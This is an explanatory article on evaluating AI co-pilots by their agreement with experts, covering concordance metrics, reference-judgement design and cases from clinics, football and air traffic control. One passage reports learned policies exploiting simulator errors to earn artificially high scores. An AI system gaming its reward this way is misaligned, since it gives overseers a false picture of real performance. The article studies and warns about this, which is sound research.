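# Measuring how far AI co-pilots agree with the experts they advise

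## What an expert co-pilot does and what is measured

An expert co-pilot is an AI system that recommends actions to a qualified person, who makes the final decision. That person may be a physician choosing a treatment, an air traffic controller keeping aircraft apart, or a race strategist deciding when a car should stop for tyres. The name comes from aviation. Sellen and Horvitz (2023) explain in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that a co-pilot may monitor, suggest and take over tasks, but the pilot makes the critical decisions and carries the responsibility.

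Researchers often judge these systems by agreement, meaning how closely their recommendations match what experts chose in the same situations. Medical papers usually call this concordance. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of language models in tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists decide a patient's treatment. In 29 of them, the researchers compared the model's recommendations with the board's actual decisions. Agreement does not directly measure whether the advice is good or whether it would help, which is probably what people who ask for the figure want to know.

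### One recommendation from start to finish

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a co-pilot called AI Consult. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a supervised internship who often has no specialist to ask. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow alert on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started medication.

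The software had only Njeri's notes as input. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the complaint, the clinical notes or the diagnosis and moves on, the record system sends everything written so far to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green requires no action, yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red blocks the next step until the clinician acknowledges it.

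The software gets from the notes to the suggested action by applying a policy, which is a rule, usually a learned one, that maps a situation to a recommended action. The clinician then makes the decision. Njeri could have ignored the alert, and the decision rested on a heart sound that the software could not detect.

Whether she and the co-pilot agreed depends on when her decision is measured. Before the alert, she was going to send the child home. Afterwards, her decision matched the recommendation. A researcher who looked only at the finished record would count an agreement and miss the disagreement that asking her before the alert would have revealed.

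### Four ways to build the policy

Three of the usual methods share a notation. At each step t there is a state S_t (what the decider knows), an action A_t and, in two of the three, a reward R_t, a number that scores how well things went. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, use the standard definition of a policy's value, the total reward one can expect from following it:

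V(π) = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T]

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a policy with a high value, traditionally by trial and error. Trial and error is too dangerous with real patients or aircraft, so developers run the trials where errors do no harm.

One such place is a simulator, a program that takes the current state and an action and computes what happens next. The learning algorithm runs many simulated episodes and shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more reward. In *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, for instance, Méndez and Thraves (2026) rewarded their pit-stop policies for fast laps and good finishing positions. Since the reward does not depend on copying experts, the policy may learn good actions that experts overlook.

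The algorithm may also find actions that are good only in the simulator, using small errors in the simulator's physics or rules to get an artificially high score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this "simulator exploitation", and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns of the same problem with robots.

In one careful test, making a simulator more accurate did not reliably produce a better policy. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, started with a published neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, and further trained 18 copies of it on data from a separate physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model's behavior better than the original network did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained walking policies in the copies and ran those policies in the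 physics model. The original network had produced policies that walked, but 13 of the 18 copies produced policies that failed.

Records of past decisions are the other harmless place. Offline reinforcement learning takes logged sequences of states, actions and rewards and estimates which policy would have produced the most reward. It is common in medicine, where sepsis dosing is the usual test case. But doctors do not assign treatments at random. The sickest patients tend to get the strongest drugs and also die more often, so an algorithm with only part of the doctor's information can wrongly attribute the deaths to the drugs. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that a policy may favour rare actions where the records hold the least evidence about them. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, the learning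 algorithm's own estimates of value were 5 to 131 times too high.

Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, uses no reward. The developer trains a model to predict which action experts took in each state, and the policy recommends that action. Matsson and colleagues used decision trees to sort patients into groups and recommended the treatment clinicians had chosen most often in each group. The records came from many practitioners, so following the majority could reduce the effect of one doctor's quirks. Matsson and colleagues estimated that such policies would on average do somewhat better than current practice in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. But imitation also copies habits that most of the experts share. Méndez and Thraves criticise earlier pit-stop models, which learned from past races and so tended to repeat past strategies, good or bad.

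Imitation methods train a policy to agree with experts, so a high agreement score mostly confirms that the training worked. The same score from a policy that learned in a simulator, without any expert examples, would be more surprising and therefore more informative.

The newest method needs no task-specific training. A developer writes instructions for a general language model, and the model and instructions together serve as the policy. Penda's prompt describes the clinic's setting, summarizes the relevant guidelines and gives worked examples of green, yellow and red responses. Korom and colleagues point out that this lets Penda switch models at any time and change how readily the tool raises an alarm by rewording the prompt.

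Prompted models tend to do well where a written guideline covers the case. They do worse where the decision depends on something missing from the prompt, and Konzmann and colleagues give a patient's frailty and a hospital's limited resources as examples. Answers can also vary between runs with identical input. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) reports running each of 30 cases through GPT-5.4 three times for each of three sets of guidelines. All three runs gave the same answer in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline set. Strictly speaking, then, a single run measures the agreement of only one draw from the policy.

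### Agreement, decision quality and effect

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Agreement compares the co-pilot's recommendation with the expert's choice. Decision quality is the correctness or expected outcome of a decision, whoever made it. The effect of the advice is the difference between what the expert decides with the co-pilot and what the same expert would have decided without it.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A physician decides whether to admit or send home each of 100 patients, and later events show which choice was right. Working alone, the physician is right 85 times.

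Co-pilot A contradicts the physician in five cases and is wrong in all five. The physician rejects the advice each time. Co-pilot B contradicts the physician in 20 cases and is right in 12. The physician feels sure about most of those 12 and accepts the correction in only three. In the eight cases where B is wrong, the physician feels unsure and accepts its advice in six.

| | Matches the physician's own choice | Right on its own | Physician right after advice |
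|---|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot A | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Co-pilot B | 80 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

A agrees with the physician more than B does but makes worse decisions. B makes better decisions than the physician, yet the physician does worse with B's advice than without it. The other two columns don't determine the last one, because it also depends on which advice the physician believes.

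Real studies show the same gaps, though less neatly. Measuring decision quality requires a standard other than the expert's own choice, such as the patient's later outcome or, failing that, a guideline or an independent panel. Krollmann and colleagues compared both ChatGPT and the tumour board with German guidelines. Each fully matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases, but both did so in only 17. Only ChatGPT matched them in four cases, and only the board in another four. Scoring the model by its agreement with the board would count all eight against it. In the remaining five cases neither fully matched the guidelines, though the two could still have agreed with each other. A board may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so matching guidelines is also only a stand-in for decision quality.

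The effect of the advice is harder to measure because someone has to find out what the expert would have done alone. One way is to withhold the advice until the expert has decided. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a board discussed 17 patients as usual and saw the recommendations of two language models only after it had decided. In 16 of the 17 cases, one of the models had matched the board on whether to aim for a cure. The board substantially improved its plan in one case, where a model had pointed out a missing follow-up examination.

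That single case had to be a disagreement, because advice can improve an expert's independent judgement only by contradicting it, as Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice*. They also conclude that a less accurate model may be the better adviser if it is strong where a particular expert is weak.

The other way to measure the effect is to give the co-pilot to some experts and not others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this with AI Consult in a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

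The effect depends on which outcome is measured. The odds that the panel would find a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. Treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, did not differ significantly. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Better plans may have helped patients a little, but the trial was too small to tell.

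Some papers use "alignment" to mean agreement with expert judgement. This can cause confusion, because in AI safety the word usually means, much more broadly, that a system's goals and behaviour fit human values or intentions. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* uses the narrower sense when it reports that models matched a cancer team's decisions in roughly 60 to 70% of cases and calls this a meaningful degree of alignment. A co-pilot could match every prescription a cardiologist writes, and that would be almost no evidence of how the underlying model behaves elsewhere.

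### Why agreement is the usual measure

Agreement is popular in large part because it takes fewer resources to measure than patient outcomes do. Krollmann and colleagues needed 30 written-up cases, a ChatGPT Plus account and a surgeon to grade the answers. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures, because such failures are so rare in primary care.

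Agreement can also be measured without outcome data. The board's decisions are already on file, whereas the outcomes may take years to arrive or may never have been recorded. Even a complete record doesn't show how the patient would have fared under the co-pilot's choice when the expert disagreed and the expert's choice was followed.

The last reason, a decent practical one, is that experts will not use advice they find absurd. Wolczynski and colleagues note that disagreements take experts time to resolve, and that this has contributed to people abandoning such tools. When Penda was testing AI Consult, the tool at first raised red alerts whenever parts of a patient's history were missing from the notes. Korom and colleagues concede that these alerts were not unreasonable. But acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how the clinicians wrote up a visit, and clinicians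 who see too many alerts may start to ignore them. Penda chose a more lenient threshold, which brought the co-pilot closer to what its clinicians already did.

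## Choosing which expert judgements to compare with

Researchers compare a co-pilot's recommendations with experts' choices, called reference decisions. They can take these from a tumour board's records, ask experts to decide the same cases afresh, convene a panel, or show experts the co-pilot's option and ask whether they would accept it. The same co-pilot can get very different scores from these methods, so researchers should decide whose judgement to collect, on which cases, based on what information and in answer to what question, preferably before looking at any of the recommendations.

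### Which experts, and how many

The obvious experts are the co-pilot's users, or the people they would consult if they could. If Penda compared AI Consult with its own clinical officers, it would learn how far the tool departs from current practice. A comparison with hospital paediatricians would come closer to showing whether the tool can stand in for the specialist a clinical officer often can't reach.

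The choice can change the result a good deal. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TacEleven*, worked with the French club AJ Auxerre on a system that suggests alternative attacking moves in football. They showed 50 real moves, each with the system's alternative, to 24 players, nine practitioners such as coaches, and three experts from the club. Overall, the raters judged 44% of the alternatives better than the real move and 27% worse. The club's experts judged 34% better and 41% worse. Two thirds of the raters were players, so the overall figure mostly reflects players' opinions, and the people likeliest to use such a system were less impressed. (The paper's appendix describes a different group, of five club experts, 20 enthusiasts and 20 youth players, so the group sizes are uncertain.)

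Experts with different jobs also notice different things. In *TacticAI*, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant for corner kicks on five people at Liverpool FC: three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant. One task was to name the attackers most likely to touch the ball first. The raters' results fell into three statistically distinct groups, one containing a single person. Some raters named three to five players for almost every corner, while others usually named one. Wang and colleagues counted a match if any of those names was among the model's top three, so a rater who named more players had more chances to agree. The average agreement was 79%, but that figure depends partly on how many players the raters named.

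With only one expert per case, a researcher can't tell whether a disagreement is due to an unusual recommendation from the co-pilot or an unusual judgement from the expert. Adding experts helps, though by less each time. Suppose a case has two options, and each expert independently has an 80% chance of choosing the one that most of the profession would choose. A majority of three experts will choose it 90% of the time, and a majority of seven 97%. Real experts share training and habits, so adding more of them probably helps less than this. Three per case seems a sensible minimum when experts are short of time. A larger group can then judge a subset of the cases to measure how much experts disagree with each other, which provides a human benchmark for the co-pilot's score.

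### Which cases

A critical decision is one where the available actions lead to materially different outcomes. In many jobs, few decisions are critical, so average agreement over all decisions can hide how much the co-pilot and the experts agree on the critical ones.

Suppose 5% of decisions are critical, and a co-pilot matches the experts on 98% of the routine ones but only 40% of the critical ones. Its overall agreement is

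0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

A random sample of 100 cases would contain about five critical ones, too few to reveal the problem. Estimating the 40% rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 critical cases, so a researcher sampling at random would need roughly 1,800 cases in total.

Sampling critical and routine cases separately, and reporting agreement for each, takes much less work. Pooling 100 of each in this example would give a raw agreement of 69%, which does not reflect the mix of cases in real work. To recover the overall figure, the researcher multiplies each group's agreement by its share of real decisions and adds the results, as in the sum above.

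Researchers have to decide in advance which cases are critical, either by writing a rule or by asking experts who won't be judging the cases. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) used a rule in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, which compared treatment policies with the judgement of three intensive care consultants. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Only 35% of the patients in the database had received vasopressors, so a random draw might have produced few vasopressor decisions to judge. Li and colleagues therefore required that at least half of their 10 patients had received them.

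That is a rough stand-in for criticality, since a patient on vasopressors also has quiet hours. They also used only records at least 48 hours long, to have a meaningful course of treatment to show. This may have worked against selecting for criticality, because it excluded anyone who died within two days.

Choosing cases by their outcome is riskier. For one questionnaire, Zhao and colleagues took ten well-known failed attacks from a match between Paris Saint-Germain and Monaco, generated five alternatives to each, and asked how many of the five a team could adopt. The average was 2.63. The question is a natural one because coaches do study failures, but when everyone knows that the human choice failed, the alternatives are compared with a low standard. Choosing cases in which the co-pilot and the expert disagree causes a similar problem. These cases are the best ones for studying disagreement,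 but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

The test cases must also be new to the policy. Otherwise, a policy that learned by imitation could score well by reproducing decisions from its training data.

### What the experts see

Experts can judge from the same information as the co-pilot, or from everything they would have at work. When the information is the same, a disagreement reflects a difference in judgement. When experts have more, a disagreement may only reflect something the co-pilot had no access to, such as a sound heard through a stethoscope. Equal information is better for diagnosing the co-pilot's policy, while full information is better for predicting what will happen in use, because the co-pilot will still lack the same information there.

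Li and colleagues gave their consultants patient data similar to what they had trained the models on. To check whether that was enough, they suggested scoring the dose that the treating doctor actually gave alongside the policies' doses. If consultants who see only the on-screen data choose roughly the same dose as the doctor at the bedside, the data probably include most of what mattered.

Researchers should hide some information from the experts. Wang and colleagues removed the names of teams and players, which kept raters from favouring a famous defender. But without the names, the raters could call two of the suggestions only possibly useful, because it depended on whether the defender was fit or strong enough for the run. Researchers should also hide the outcome, since a reasonable medical decision looks worse to someone who knows that the patient died. The experts should record their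 own choices before they see the co-pilot's advice, because choices made after seeing it measure its influence on them.

### What to ask for

The table compares five kinds of judgement that can serve as the reference.

| Judgement | What biases it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded past decision | Shortages, patients' wishes and local habits that the record leaves out; practice that has since changed | A cheap first check on many cases |
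| Fresh choice, made without seeing the advice | A written case is thinner than a real one, and nothing is at stake | The main comparison, if experts have the time |
| Panel consensus | Senior or confident members sway the others; the final answer hides a split | High-stakes cases in which discussion can settle the facts |
| Rating of acceptability | Raters are lenient towards an option already in front of them | Several actions are reasonable, or the aim is to find dangerous ones |
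| Blind preference between the co-pilot's option and a human's | Familiar style wins votes; a poor human option makes the co-pilot look good | The aim is to learn whether the co-pilot improves on current practice |

The great strength of recorded decisions is that the experts who made them were treating real patients and bore the consequences. But these decisions are often out of date. If a new drug has since become available, a co-pilot may disagree with a choice that was correct a year ago, a problem that complicated some studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology. If clinicians were already using the co-pilot, it may also have influenced the decisions they recorded, as it did Njeri's.

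Panels pool knowledge, but they produce one answer whether the members were unanimous or split three to two. A co-pilot that gives the minority's answer has made a different sort of mistake from one that recommends something nobody considered. To record how members disagreed, researchers can have them vote privately before the discussion and keep those votes as well as the verdict.

### Preferred doses and acceptable doses

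Doses are an awkward thing to match exactly. Two good doctors may differ by a little, and a policy that falls between them agrees with neither. Li and colleagues therefore asked each consultant for a preferred dose and a measure of uncertainty about it. Together these describe a bell curve for each consultant, with its peak at the preferred dose. If p_i(a) is the height of consultant i's curve at dose a, and there are N consultants, the two scores are

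P-score(a) = [p_1(a) + … + p_N(a)] / N

C-score(a) = (number of consultants with p_i(a) ≥ 0.01) / N

The P-score is high when a dose is close to what the consultants would have chosen. The C-score is the share of consultants who would accept the dose, even if it is some way from the one they would prefer. Li and colleagues also counted the doses with a C-score of zero, which none of the three consultants would accept.

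The paper applies the scores to the treating doctor's recorded dose, a policy published in 2018 that uses only the patient's current state, and the paper's own policy, which also uses the patient's history.

| | Recorded dose | 2018 policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids, P-score | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluids, C-score | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| Fluids, acceptable to nobody | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
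| Vasopressors, P-score | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressors, C-score | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressors, acceptable to nobody | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

For fluids, the P-scores are nearly identical, so they don't show that 13.3% of the recorded doses were acceptable to none of the consultants, compared with 3.3% of the new policy's doses. Li and colleagues suggest that in such cases the data may have missed something that happened to the patient. A policy that matched those recorded doses would have increased its agreement score by recommending doses that all three consultants, working from the same sort of data, would have refused.

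The vasopressor figures show the opposite danger. Nearly a quarter of the 2018 policy's doses were acceptable to none of the experts, which is much more serious than a low average.

The trial was a small pilot. The percentages in the table are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 dosing decisions, so the difference between 13.3% and 3.3% is probably four decisions versus one. A policy also gets a better C-score when the consultants judging it are unsure, because an unsure consultant has a wide curve and accepts almost any dose. The 0.01 threshold, as printed, depends on the unit of measurement, because the height of a bell curve changes when doses are converted from millilitres to litres. Asking each expert for the lowest and highest dose they would accept avoids that problem and is easier to explain.

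### Blind preference in football

If a co-pilot gives better advice than the experts, that advice is still scored as a mismatch when we measure agreement. A blind preference test can at least show whether experts think the co-pilot's option is better.

Wang and colleagues ran a side-by-side comparison with their five Liverpool raters. TacticAI moved the defenders slightly in 50 real corners to make a shot less likely, and the raters saw the real and adjusted positions together. The researchers swapped the two versions in a random subset so that the order wouldn't reveal which was real. A majority of raters preferred the adjusted version in 45 of the 50 cases.

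The blinding seems to have worked fairly well. In a separate task, raters trying to tell real corners from generated ones got an average F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines the share of a rater's positive calls that are right with the share of true positives the rater catches. The score is hard to interpret here because, if half the corners were real, someone who called every one real would score 0.67. More convincing evidence is that raters called real and generated corners "real" about equally often.

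How impressive the 45 out of 50 is depends on the alternative, which was where the defenders actually stood when the ball was kicked. That may not be where their coach had told them to stand. The raters thought the tool would be most useful for spotting players who had ignored instructions, so TacticAI may often have corrected a player's mistake without changing the coach's plan much. The improvements may also be small, which a preference vote would not show. In 100 other corners that had led to shots, the adjustments cut the system's own estimate of the chance of a shot only from 75% to 69%.

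TacEleven blinded its raters for only part of its evaluation. In the first of its four questionnaires, raters saw a real and a generated move in random order and had to identify the real one, with "cannot distinguish" as a third answer. They were right 43.5% of the time and wrong about as often, so they could hardly tell the two apart. But Zhao and colleagues labelled both moves when they asked raters which was better. The ratings in favour of the system therefore include any bias the raters had for or against AI in football, and we can't tell which way it pushed them. The same problem affects the ratings of longer moves of several passes, where the club's experts judged 41% of the generated moves better than the real sequence and 31% worse. Zhao and colleagues already had the blind pairs, so they could easily have asked which of the two unlabelled moves was better.

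### An examination for air traffic control agents

Expert ratings are easier to defend when the profession already uses the same criteria to judge people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from the five-month basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, gives trainees under the aviation regulator's rules. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in fictional airspace and then face exercises they have never seen. The researchers rebuilt both sets in their simulator. AI agents could practise on the first set without limit, but the developers kept the second hidden.

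Each agent directed simulated aircraft in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched, wrote a report and graded four competencies (safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring airspace) on a four-point scale. A separate assessor then read the three reports together and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass. An isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, though a pattern of errors may. The agents controlled the aircraft themselves instead of advising a controller, but the same kind of assessment would suit a co-pilot's recommendations.

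Before relying on such grades, one should know whether different instructors would give the same ones. Carvell and colleagues collected 19 scenarios, some with human trainees in control and some with agents, and at least seven instructors scored each. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that two instructors put the runs in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group, was 0.64. The two figures are really one finding, because for m raters with an average rank correlation r,

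W = [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m

and with eight raters a correlation of 0.59 gives a W of 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, both measures fell far below these values. The instructors were also about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring humans.

Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement. At 0.59, it is clearly better than chance, but a single instructor's score is still fairly noisy. That is a good reason for the college to have an assessor weigh several written reports.

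Neither of the two agents, Hawk and Falcon, passed. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet the safety requirements.

| Agent and test date | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

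Hawk improved after its developers acted on the assessor's comments, for example by changing its rules to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. The paper describes only three examination exercises, so the August test probably reused them, and some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

In January, the instructors gave Falcon lower marks than Hawk for controlling because Falcon's highly optimised routes looked less like the technique the college teaches. This could reflect the bias towards familiar style that affects any expert rating, but style also has a practical purpose in this job. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that optimised routes can look erratic to controllers and are harder to put into standard radio instructions.

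Controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon did so in all its exercises but still failed on safety, and the assessor's summary noted "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk also kept its aircraft apart, but the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. For example, one aircraft may be climbing towards the level of another whose path it will cross. An agent may calculate that the other aircraft will be well clear by the time the first reaches its level, and let the climb continue. The aircraft will stay apart if the calculation is right, but a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could make it wrong, and nobody could intervene if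 the radio failed. A trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it resume once the two had passed each other.

Both methods look perfect in the simulator if we measure only the distance between aircraft. Three half-hour exercises are very unlikely to include the rare failure that would distinguish them. The instructors could tell them apart because they judged the decisions and knew what might have gone wrong. This is the best argument for paying experts to rate a co-pilot's recommendations, and for having them write down their reasons, even when a good outcome measure exists.

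Developers can sometimes turn such reasons into an automatic test. Kent and colleagues are designing an agent called Mallard that simulates each plan before acting on it. The plan has to keep aircraft apart if the wind varies, if pilots respond late, and if the agent can give no more instructions for 15 minutes. So far Mallard has had only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios.

### When experts differ on values

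Some disagreements would remain even if the experts had perfect information. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, both hit by a car. The thief has the worse injuries. A language model treated the thief first when it had no special instructions, but treated the other person first when instructed to give weight to moral merit. Competent medics could defend either choice, and a majority vote among them would measure how common each set of values is in the sample.

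One solution is to make the value part of the question. The researcher defines a decision-maker attribute, such as willingness to take risks, labels each available action as high or low on it, and tests whether the system picks the action that fits a chosen target. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this for medical triage, the sorting of patients by priority, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios covering six attributes: sticking to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert, and utilitarianism (aiming to do the most good overall). Each scenario's writer labelled its choices, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

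The score, alignment accuracy, is the share of scenarios in which the system's choice carries the target label. A system that ignores the target averages about 50% across high and low targets, because a choice that matches one usually doesn't match the other. Hu and colleagues got their best results from a version of Meta's Llama 2, which reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. They asked the model the same question five times with instructions to be high on the attribute and five times with instructions to be low. An answer counted for a choice if the instructions matched the target and against it if they were the opposite. With a single prompt, the four general models that Ravichandran and colleagues tested on the same scenarios scored 66 to 75%. A system built to weigh how values bear on a choice reached 83%.

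These models are old now, and the test is small. Both papers average over attributes, so the three scenarios about protocol together count as much as the 21 about utilitarianism. The people who wrote the scenarios also labelled them, so the score shows that a system can follow a description of a value, but not yet that it decides as any particular medic would.

Connecting the attributes to real people requires measuring them in real people. In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to do this. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), it seeks to match algorithms to the attributes of trusted humans and to produce an alignment score that can establish appropriate trust.

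The programme's evaluation team has tried this with US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first had each participant decide a set of cases, to measure attributes such as how strongly they favour patients from their own unit. The participants then saw the decisions of several AI systems. Some systems had target attributes close to the participant's own, some had targets far from them, and a baseline system had no target.

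*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper on triage decisions, analysed results from 64 participants. Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own values, but the correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5% of the variation in trust. Alignment made more difference when participants chose which system they would delegate to. They picked the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time.

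Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) repeated the exercise in trials in October 2025. Medics reviewed a decision-maker's choices and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, so their opinions of AI could not affect their ratings. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no results.

Maximising trust is slightly worrying here, because people trusted systems that shared their priorities, whether or not those priorities were good. A medic may also not be free to act on some of the attributes. The tendency to favour one's own unit is real and worth measuring, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A co-pilot that matched a medic on that attribute would score well while helping the medic break the rule. Before using this kind of matching,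 an institution has to decide which attributes the co-pilot may take from its user and which it should hold fixed.

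## Calculating agreement

Once the reference decisions are collected, each case pairs the expert's choice with the co-pilot's recommendation. How to calculate agreement from these pairs depends on the kind of action. Starting a drug is a yes-or-no decision, levels of care have an order, diagnoses often come as a ranked list, and a dose is a number.

### Acting or not acting

Suppose an expert makes 1,000 decisions about whether to act. The expert acts 40 times and the system recommends acting 40 times, but only 10 of these cases overlap.

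| | System acts | System does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acts | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Expert does not act | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of cases in which they match:

p_o = (10 + 930) / 1,000 = 94%

Nearly all of this 94% agreement comes from the 930 cases in which neither the system nor the expert acted. A system that never acted would score higher, at 96%, because it would match the expert in 960 cases. The 94% figure is realistic, as the agreement reported for one Formula 1 pit-stop policy is the same.

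Cohen's kappa allows for this. It starts from the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance if each acted as often as now, but on cases picked at random. Both would then act in 0.04 × 0.04 of cases and both would hold back in 0.96 × 0.96, so the expected agreement is

p_e = 0.0016 + 0.9216 = 92.3%

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.940 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

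A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The system that never acts has an expected agreement of 96%, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0. The formula also works for several actions with no natural order, such as a choice among three drugs. To get the expected agreement, p_e, one multiplies the expert's frequency for each action by the system's and adds the products.

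When the action is rare, the most useful figure is usually agreement on acting. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, call this positive agreement and divide the number of joint actions by the average number of actions:

10 / [(40 + 40) / 2] = 25%

This measure is the same as the F1 score. It combines the actions the system missed with the needless ones it recommended, so it helps to also report the share of the expert's actions that the system recommended and the share of the system's recommended actions that the expert took. Both shares are 25% here, but they are equal only because the system recommends actions as often as the expert takes them.

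### When one action dominates

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the deciders. Suppose the expert and the system each act in 90% of the cases that call for action and in 5% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. If half of all cases call for action, kappa is 0.72. If only 2% do, kappa is 0.23, even though both deciders are just as skilled and raw agreement has risen from 86% to 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing AI systems to grade other systems, warns that kappa can fall towards zero in this way.

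Agreement on acting falls too, from 86% to 28%. So neither figure can be compared across studies with different mixes of cases, and a researcher who samples extra critical cases should expect higher values than daily work would give.

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that hold up better when one action dominates. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) sets expected agreement at 50% whatever the deciders do, which reduces it to 2p_o − 1. Gwet's AC1 puts 2q(1 − q) in place of p_e, where q is the average of the two deciders' rates of acting. For a co-pilot, these remedies can be worse than the problem:

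| System | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on acting | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts 40 times, 10 of them with the expert | 94% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Never acts | 96% | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Acts 80 times, including all 40 of the expert's | 96% | 0.65 | 67% | 0.92 | 0.95 |

AC1 is highest for the system that never acts. Neither PABAK nor raw agreement distinguishes that system from the one that catches everything the expert catches.

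AC1 can still help distinguish items that raters disagree about from items they rarely tick. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026), three emergency physicians judged from the same records whether 117 patients had needed their urinary catheters. One checklist item was a bladder disorder caused by nerve damage. The senior physician ticked it for six patients, another for 44 and the third for none. Kappa was about zero for this item, but also for items that the physicians rarely ticked and rarely disagreed about. The item's AC1 was one of the two lowest on the checklist.

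But AC1 was misleading for the final verdict. The senior physician judged 10 catheters unnecessary, while one colleague chose only one of those 10 and no others. The two still agreed on 92.3% of patients, with an AC1 of 0.92, but their kappa was 0.17 and their agreement on "unnecessary" was 18%.

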